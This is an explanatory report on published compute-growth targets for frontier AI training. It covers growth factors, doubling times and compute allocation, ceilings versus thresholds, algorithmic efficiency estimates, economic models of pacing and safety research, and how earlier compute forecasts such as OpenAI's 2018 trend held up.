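# Non-binding compute-growth targets for frontier AI training: are published trajectories honoured, revised or ignored?

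## What is a compute-growth target, and when does it count as kept?

A compute-growth target is a published statement of how fast the computing power ("compute") behind leading AI models will, or should, grow. Compute is one of the main inputs to AI progress and one of the easier ones to count. Companies announce how much they plan to buy, analysts project past growth forward, and people who want slower AI development propose limits. Most of these statements are not legally binding, and their value depends on what the publisher does afterwards. Judging whether a target was kept requires care with units, because a company can stay within the target in one unit while exceeding it in another.

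### Units and growth factors

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), notable models in 2010 took about 10¹⁵ FLOP on average. Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a publicly reported compute budget, took 10²⁵, ten billion times as much. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOP to measure training runs and FLOPS to measure the hardware that could carry them out.

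Analysts usually express growth as a growth factor, which is how many times larger a quantity is after one year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth factor for the training compute of frontier language models at 5 since 2020. To turn a growth factor *g* into a doubling time, find the fraction of a year after which the quantity has doubled:

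doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log *g*

With *g* = 5 and logarithms to base 10, the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or 5.2 months. The 0.699, rounded to 0.7, is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that compute gains each year, which is a third way of giving the same rate. A growth factor of 4 means doubling every six months.

Small differences in the annual growth factor compound, so after five years a factor of 4 gives 1,024 times the starting compute and a factor of 5 gives 3,125 times. Estimates of past growth are not precise enough to rule out gaps of that size. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) gives a doubling time of 6.0 months for ordinary-sized models between 2016 and 2022, with a range of 4.6 to 8.5 months. For the largest models of the same years, the central estimate is 10.3 months, or a growth factor of only about 2.2. So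 a growth factor means little unless its publisher says which models it covers.

The unit the publisher counts also matters. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has disclosed that the electrical power of the computers it uses roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the same machines into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and finds that this count quadrupled each year, faster than power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Over the two years, power grew about 9.5 times and H100 equivalents about 17 times. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* measures money spent on compute instead, and gives a yearly growth factor of 4 for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and 3 for OpenAI.

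| What grows | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's computers, in H100-equivalents | about 4 | about 6 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 | 6 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| OpenAI's computers, in gigawatts | about 3 | about 7.5 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 | 7.6 months |
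| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9 months |

These figures, all from Epoch AI, are roughly consistent. Epoch finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the 3.5-fold growth in training cost by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the growth factor for training compute, although the periods do not match exactly. A developer that promised to limit its *spending* growth to 3.5-fold a year could therefore still expand its training compute about fivefold a year.

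### Where a developer's compute goes

Developers use their chips for more than training. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes three uses that compete for the same chips. Serving customers means running finished models to answer questions or write code. Capability research means training stronger models and testing better methods. Safety research aims to make those models less likely to cause harm. Gan's economic model starts from an assumed split of 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety.

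The split of compute between customers and research and development (R&D) varies by company and year. OpenAI's 2025 compute was divided about equally between the two, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. Anthropic leaned further towards R&D. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of this served paying customers, while at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things, including compute allocation. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that safety work received 6% of the compute the company used for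 AI R&D in a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026.

Capability research divides into experiments and the final training run, which produces the model a company releases and is much the smaller part. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final run's share of that spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. These estimates have wide margins, and they measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

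Whether a target was kept can depend on whether it covers only final training runs or all development compute, including experiments. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, since OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI had promised that year not to increase its training compute, it would have kept the promise for final runs but probably broken it for development as a whole.

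### Five kinds of statement

People use "target" loosely for at least five different things.

- A *forecast* is a statement of what its author expects, with no promise attached. Example: Epoch AI recommends growth of 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline for expectations about training compute.
- A *build-out plan* is a published aim to reach at least a given amount of chips, power or spending. Example: OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.
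- A *threshold* is a level at which a duty such as testing or notification begins. Example: the European Union's AI Act sets thresholds in FLOP, above which a model's developer faces extra obligations.
- A *ceiling* is a level of compute or capability that a developer says it will not exceed. Example: Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies hold capability research to 15% of their compute.
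- A *promise tied to compute growth* is an undertaking that falls due when compute has grown by a set amount. Example: a developer says it will repeat its safety tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) has grown fourfold.

Thresholds and ceilings are the easiest to confuse, and the literature does not always distinguish them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible "initial ceiling", but they mean a level that triggers closer scrutiny, which is a threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* states more clearly that a compute threshold should serve as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, not as an end in itself. A developer can train above a threshold if it carries out the required tests, but training above its own ceiling breaks its commitment regardless of testing.

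A promise of a share of compute differs from a promise tied to compute growth. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, for research on controlling superintelligent AI. Because the pledge covered only compute secured by that date, the amount promised did not rise as the company bought more chips.

Whether exceeding or falling short of a compute figure counts as failure depends on whether the figure was a plan, a ceiling or a forecast. If OpenAI spent $60 billion on compute in 2026, it would have beaten its build-out plan, and the investors and suppliers who wanted the capacity would call that a success. If a company adopted a 15% ceiling and then put 20% of its compute into capability research, it would have failed. A forecaster whose number turns out too low has made an error but hasn't broken a promise. A data centre that opens a year late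 can make a company miss its build-out plan while keeping it under a ceiling it would otherwise have exceeded.

Some ceilings also apply only under certain conditions. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) uses "pacing" to mean intervening to delay the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. He separates unconditional pacing, such as a 10% cap on compute for AI R&D that applies throughout, from conditional pacing, which applies only when a risk assessment or capability test shows that it is needed. A conditional limit is harder to check from outside, because a company that shows no sign of slowing down may be in breach, or the condition may never have arisen.

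### The test and the four verdicts

To tell whether a target was kept, we need to know what the company or author published and when, the unit, the baseline (the growth that would have happened without the target), the outcome given in a later report, and whether anyone explained any difference between the target and the outcome.

The date matters because companies edit their web pages and policies, and a later version may set an easier target. The unit matters for the reasons above, and especially when the target is a share, because a constant share of a growing stock is a growing amount, as Gan points out. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that devotes 64% of its compute to capability research. If that company cut the share to 15% and its total compute kept growing fourfold a year, capability research would be back to its original amount of compute in a little over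 twelve months, even though the company had stayed within the ceiling throughout.

To illustrate the verdicts, suppose a developer called Northfield used 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest final training run of 2026. In January 2027 it publishes a ceiling that lets its largest run grow by at most a factor of 4 a year, so the limit for 2027 is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Verdict | Meaning | What Northfield does in 2027 |
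|---|---|---|
| Honoured | Met as published | Reports a largest run of 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revised | Openly changed | Announces in October that the factor is now 6, gives its reasons, and trains with 5.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Ignored | Missed or dropped without explanation | Trains with 5.5 × 10²⁶ and never mentions the ceiling again |
| Untestable | Impossible to judge from public data | Publishes no figure, while outside estimates run from 2.5 to 7 × 10²⁶ |

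If Northfield explained the overrun only afterwards, its target would still count as "revised", though advance notice is better evidence that the company took the target seriously. These terms apply more loosely to forecasts, because a forecaster makes no promise. For a forecast, "honoured" means only that growth matched the published figure.

A ceiling can also count as "honoured" without having changed anything. Suppose Northfield's engineers had already planned to triple the largest run, to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit of 4 × 10²⁶ would then be a *slack ceiling*, one above the baseline, which a company can keep without doing anything differently. If the engineers had instead planned to make the largest run 5 times bigger each year, the ceiling would cut the 2027 run by a fifth and the 2028 run by 36% (to 16 times the 2026 level instead of 25).

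Nobody observes the baseline, so it has to be estimated from earlier plans, signed contracts or the industry trend, which is only an approximate guide. If the baseline is Epoch AI's range of 4 to 5 times a year, Northfield's ceiling could require a real slowdown or none at all, depending on which end of the range is right. A ceiling set near the trend may therefore be clearly "honoured" even though its effect is unknown.

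### What "non-binding" means

A target is non-binding when missing it brings no legal penalty in itself. Missing it may still damage the company's reputation or its investors' confidence, and laws on false statements may apply if the company misled people about what it was doing.

Much of the compute behind these targets is under binding contract, whereas a voluntary ceiling has no supplier to enforce it. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments stood at about $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Its agreement with Amazon alone runs to at least $110 billion by 2036. Anthropic can redirect chips from research to customers, but it owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.

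No AI developer appears to have published an annual ceiling on its own training compute. The closest statements date from November 2026 and use other units. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports two limits on timing at Anthropic, a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training its next model and a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that all developers would share, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave neither a starting value nor an effective date.

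## What must be assumed to turn a compute figure into a pace of progress?

A ceiling on training compute limits the number of operations a developer performs, but better algorithms and data let the developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Estimating how much a ceiling would slow AI progress therefore requires an assumption about how fast this training efficiency grows, and estimates range from about 2 to 60 times a year. It also requires assumptions about whether efficiency would keep growing at the same rate under the ceiling and which of a developer's computers the ceiling covers.

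### Raw compute times efficiency

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 post by the researcher Anson Ho, sets out the reasoning. If a new method needs only a third of the compute to reach a given capability, a developer who adopts it can get as far as if its compute budget had tripled. Because compute and efficiency multiply, their growth factors do too:

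growth in effective compute = growth in raw compute × growth in efficiency

If raw compute grows fivefold in a year, close to the recent trend, and efficiency triples, effective compute grows 15-fold. Capping raw growth at twofold a year reduces that to sixfold. But if efficiency grows tenfold under the same cap, effective compute grows 20-fold, more than in the uncapped case where efficiency triples.

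| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute if raw compute grows 5x | Effective compute if raw compute grows 2x | Extra time to reach 100 times today's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 4x | 16 months |
| 3x | 15x | 6x | 10 months |
| 10x | 50x | 20x | 4 months |

So the same ceiling causes a delay of more than a year or only a few months, depending on a number the developer doesn't publish and may not know.

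The next step is to convert effective compute into capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find that a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If efficiency gains count the same as extra compute, 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute adds about 18 points a year, and 6-fold growth adds about 12. On these figures, a ceiling that cuts growth in raw compute from 5-fold to 2-fold a year removes about a third of yearly progress.

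### How fast does efficiency grow?

The usual starting point is a growth factor of about 3, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures alongside theirs: a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 that other researchers derived from the falling prices of open models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a figure of about 3.5 from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

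Anson Ho now thinks the true figure is higher. His best guess in the Epoch AI post is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, including post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. He says this judgement could change from one day to the next. He has reason to be cautious, because developers often keep their training compute secret and published estimates for pre-training range from about 1.1 to 300 a year, including error margins. One of his own papers also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and a critic calculated that this could have made its estimate up to nine times too high.

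The largest figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates this from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold fall a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives about 60-fold. For the following year, the author expects a fall of around 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

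| Source | Growth factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3 | Pre-training efficiency, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | about 3.5 | Efficiency inferred from the length of tasks models complete |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | A best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Catch-up to capability levels that others had already reached, 2023–2025 |

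Catch-up rates are a poor guide to how fast the leading developer would advance under a compute ceiling, because followers can train on the output of a stronger model and the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DistilBERT, an early example of this technique, called distillation, that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Some of the measured catch-up may also come from developers tuning their models to the benchmarks.

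Catch-up rates do matter for a fixed compute ceiling. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take about 4 × 10²³ two years later. At 60-fold a year, it would take about 3 × 10²². A company could then stay far below a ceiling of 10²⁶ and still build what the ceiling was meant to prevent. A limit on results, such as the perplexity-based one proposed by OpenAI's chief scientist, avoids this particular problem.

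### Would a ceiling slow efficiency gains too?

Researchers test new methods by training models, so a shortage of compute could slow the search for better ones. The table of ceilings above leaves out this effect and treats efficiency growth as independent of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries took, covering 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original publication's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware.

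Many of the innovations took very little compute. Developing the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some needed a large cluster for testing. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the list, as would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

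The compute used for innovations has grown, though, by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that took a negligible amount. If that continues, the median innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025. If a developer doubled its largest run every year from 2025, its 2028 run would use 80 to 800 times the compute needed for the median innovation. A ceiling on growth would therefore leave plenty of room for experiments of this size.

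Barnett's count is limited for our purpose because it covers the experiments that authors published but leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. It also gives every innovation equal weight, so half the innovations may not account for half the progress.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the modern components of a small Transformer one at a time with older ones, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a total reduction of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

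Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformers' efficiency advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Rebalancing compute between larger models and more training data, which also matters more at larger scale, reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. That total gain corresponds to efficiency growing by a factor of 2.1 a year.

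The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Barnett measures the compute needed to discover a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measure the compute needed to benefit from it. Inventing the Transformer took one machine, but most of its advantage appeared only when developers trained much larger models. If future innovations behave the same way, researchers could still discover them under a compute ceiling but would miss much of the gain. The ceiling could also cause researchers to overlook good methods, because a method that helps only at large scale looks unremarkable in a small test.

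This evidence also has gaps. Gundlach and colleagues used models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Ho and colleagues allowed the benefit of scale to change over time in their statistical model, they found the effect negligible. That result isn't decisive either, because compute grew over time throughout the period, which makes the effects of compute and time hard to separate statistically. Better data may also account for a large part of the gains. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

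If efficiency depends on scale, the growth factor for efficiency also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a "mixture-of-experts" design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers of the same size, so its growth against them is zero. A developer that published a ceiling on *effective* compute would have to name the reference model. Otherwise, it could choose the comparison that made its growth look slowest.

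Cunningham and colleagues use a simple pair of formulas to show how much could depend on this. In the conventional one, effective compute is efficiency times raw compute. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them:

effective compute = (the smaller of efficiency and raw compute) × raw compute

If efficiency and raw compute both start at 1 and rise to 3 and 5 respectively, both formulas give 15. If a ceiling holds raw compute to 2 while efficiency still reaches 3, the conventional formula gives 3 × 2 = 6, but the alternative gives 2 × 2 = 4 because it counts only 2 of the 3 in efficiency. If raw compute then stopped growing, progress under the alternative formula would stop too, however good the algorithms became.

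Whitfill and colleagues expect an even larger effect. They study the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They assume that only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. After a period of adjustment, algorithmic efficiency and the time horizon then both grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

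In the example, a ceiling cuts yearly growth in all research and training compute from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2, so compute doubles every 12 months instead of every 5.2. The time horizon, which doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, would then double every 16 months. Efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 3.

| Assumption about efficiency | Effective compute without a ceiling | With raw growth held to 2x |
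|---|---|---|
| Grows threefold whatever happens to compute | 15x | 6x |
| Grows threefold, but helps only as far as compute allows | 15x | 4x |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 15x | 3.2x |

Whitfill and colleagues checked the theory by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory requires, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the result as decisive. They also applied OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, models can complete tasks that take a person a month, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The researchers call this scenario mainly illustrative, and its dates depend on a trend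 measured only up to 2025.

All of these results describe research by people whose compute kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have favoured methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. Under a lasting limit, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Barnett raises the same possibility. Past data cannot show how large this response would be.

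AI systems that do research could weaken the link further. The proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that capabilities could accelerate this way, even if compute stopped growing, once each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They put the current value at 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. They think the engineers probably overstated their gain, but also that the value is rising.

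### What a limit on the largest run leaves out

The identity at the start of this section also assumes that the published figure covers the compute that produces the progress. A limit on the largest training run does not cover most of that compute. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research and development compute and uses 10 on its final run, about OpenAI's share in 2024. A year later it has 400 units, but a ceiling allows the final run only to double, to 20 units. That leaves 380 units for everything else, up from 90. Without the ceiling, a final run with the same 10% share would have used 40 units and left 360.

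One use for those units is reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from a score on each attempt. Developers use it to build models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models helps as much as using ten times more pre-training compute. Whether reinforcement learning counts towards a ceiling depends on how the developer defines a run. If the ceiling covers only pre-training, the developer can stay under it and still improve the model with any amount of reinforcement learning.

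Such a limit also doesn't cover experiments, which produce most efficiency gains. A developer can run hundreds of medium-sized tests, all well below the limit, and apply what it learns to a final run that stays within it.

The third omission is inference, the compute that runs finished models. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more inference compute, so a model can do more after training has ended. Developers also use inference to run AI systems that do research work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on inference for research overall.

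More inference can partly make up for a weaker model. Older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues draw on imply that a developer whose model is one point weaker on the Epoch index than it wanted could get the same amount of research work done by running more copies of it, using about 16% to 35% more inference compute. This seems to have limits. When METR set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements early on, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

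### Chips accumulate during a delay

Even when a limit postpones progress, the developer's stock of chips may keep growing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds an economic model around this possibility. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months throughout, and the developer uses half of it for capability research.

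Suppose the developer has 100 units of compute at the start and gives half of them, 50 units, to capability research. If it waits a year, it has 400 units, and the same 50 units are one eighth of its compute. At each later stage, it still has four times the compute it would have had without the wait, so one eighth always matches the original amount. The developer can repeat the original path exactly, one year late, with seven eighths of its compute free for safety research or customers.

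A developer can therefore make up much of a delay unless something also limits what it does afterwards. In Gan's equations, research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. If the developer waited a year and then went back to spending half its compute on capability research, it would complete the takeoff period in about 11 months instead of 18 and finish only about five months late.

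The model assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever rule the developer follows. In practice, a delay could reduce revenue or make investors more cautious, and the developer would then buy fewer chips. A ceiling on the *total* stock of compute would also prevent chips from accumulating, while a ceiling on training runs would not.

### Why a promise on both risk and delay depends on safety research

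Proposals to slow AI development often limit both danger and delay, because a long delay could let a rival overtake. Gan asks when a regulator can promise to keep both limits. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which Gan's model represents as a hazard rate, the chance per month that the loss happens if it hasn't happened yet. In the model, the regulator promises to keep the hazard below 0.049 a month across three companies and to let no stage of progress arrive more than 12 months late.

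Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes catastrophe about 94% likely within a month. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If every chip is used for safety research, and that research is as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes just over 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18 months of the full-speed path plus the 12 months of permitted delay.

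The promise depends on how productive safety research is. At half the assumed productivity, the reduction takes more than 34 months, and the regulator must break either the limit on risk or the limit on delay. The break-even point is 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 of the assumed productivity. If the regulator cannot rule out a lower value, such as one near zero, no rule can guarantee both limits. A high average productivity doesn't help, because a guarantee has to hold in the worst case that remains possible.

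A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but not enough, because it leaves no compute for developing the AI. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough for a plan that uses the accumulated chips. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research. It then repeats the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute and gives the rest to safety. Customers get nothing until month 30. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the scenario's full-speed case, and gives up 13% of the value of five years of services. If the developer instead keeps safety research at its usual 5% during the second phase, the plan needs a productivity of 1.08, which is more than the scenario assumes.

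These numbers come from assumed inputs. Most of the important inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan states that they are not estimates.

| Assumed input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe if outside assessors cap each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project |
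| Delay before a rival catches up | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Time for compute to double | 6 months | Chosen for illustration |
| Gain in learning from 20 times the usual share of safety compute | 2.7 times | Chosen for illustration |

Gan sets the assumed productivity of safety research by treating the capped-risk case as a 12-month pause and calculating how productive the research must be for that pause to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. On this assumption, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a regulator cannot tell whether the true value is above or below 0.57 times that figure.

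The plan of learning first also requires that safety methods developed on today's models keep working on stronger ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value over the takeoff period, the productivity the plan needs rises from 1.2 to 2.2 times the necessary minimum. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the plan needs 2.9 times the minimum, because it does much of its research early, while the minimum assumes the best conditions throughout. Starting from a lower chance of catastrophe does not change these ratios as long as the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion, and Gan gets the same productivity requirements at 25%, 10% and 5%.

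## How well have forecasts of training compute held up?

Forecasts of training compute have been wrong in both directions. OpenAI's 2018 trend proved far too steep within three years, and a 2022 estimate for the largest models proved too shallow. Epoch AI's estimate of 4- to 5-fold yearly growth fits the largest runs known up to mid-2025. Whether it still fits is partly unknown, because there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. These errors matter for targets because people usually judge whether a ceiling would slow anyone down by comparing it with a forecast.

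### OpenAI's trend and its critics

The first influential figure for growth in training compute came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a May 2018 post that later writers usually cite as "AI and Compute". OpenAI's researchers estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems. Between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that taught itself the board game Go, training compute grew 300,000-fold. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

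When a publication gave enough detail, the researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and a utilisation rate, usually 33%. They tried both methods on AlexNet and got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of 2 to 3, so measurement error alone doesn't explain how far later models fell below the trend.

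OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth in training compute would stop in the short term, and it gave two reasons why growth could last several more years. The largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, and companies could switch some of their much larger fleets of chips from running finished models to training. OpenAI also expected cost to limit growth eventually.

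Two months after OpenAI published its trend, Carey (2018) warned in a guest post for the research group AI Impacts that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, whereas OpenAI's trend would have produced about ten doublings. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

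Part of the problem was that the data covered only 15 systems and ended with an outlier, AlphaGo Zero, which had a large influence on the slope. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went to simulating the games it learned from, and few later systems worked that way. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master distort the trend for the largest models, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

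In *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated when OpenAI's trend would become impossible to sustain. They extended the trend line and priced computing at the rates Google charged for its own AI chips. On that projection, the largest training run would cost $450 million by the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would cost more than the $13 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson, and in June 2026 it would exceed annual US GDP. If the price of computing halved every two years, the run's cost would still exceed GDP by May 2027.

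They also checked whether enough chips existed, and estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. If OpenAI's trend continued, by the end of 2025 training a single model would require all of those chips for three years. Because the trend grows so fast, the limit would arrive only one year later even if they had undercounted the chips tenfold.

Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and perhaps already had. If the trend had held, the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release would have used about 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-3 did. Spending has grown much more slowly than the trend required. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016,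 with a range of 2.0 to 3.1.

Their broader expectation has proved less accurate. They thought future progress would come far more from efficient algorithms and hardware than from massive increases in compute, and advised governments to prioritise talent over computing power. A later CSET brief, *Summary of Scaling AI*, also judged that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Compute growth did slow from tenfold a year, but only to four- or fivefold.

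### The estimates that replaced it

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) used a much larger dataset of 123 systems. Its researchers saw two separate trends after 2015, with compute doubling about every six months for ordinary-sized models and every ten months for the largest. The largest models, trained by big companies, started with two to three orders of magnitude more compute. On this account, OpenAI had fitted one line to both groups and mistaken the jump between them for fast growth. However, the researchers had only 16 models in the group of largest models and warned that its slower growth might be noise.

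The ten-month doubling time estimated for large models in 2022 probably reflected, at least in part, which models were counted. The 2022 researchers chose their large models partly by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical cut-off. By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates and defined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Under this definition, frontier compute grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018 if the two AlphaGo systems are excluded, and 3.3-fold if they are included. A ten-month doubling implies only 2.3-fold. Epoch AI's summary estimate was 4- to 5-fold a year.

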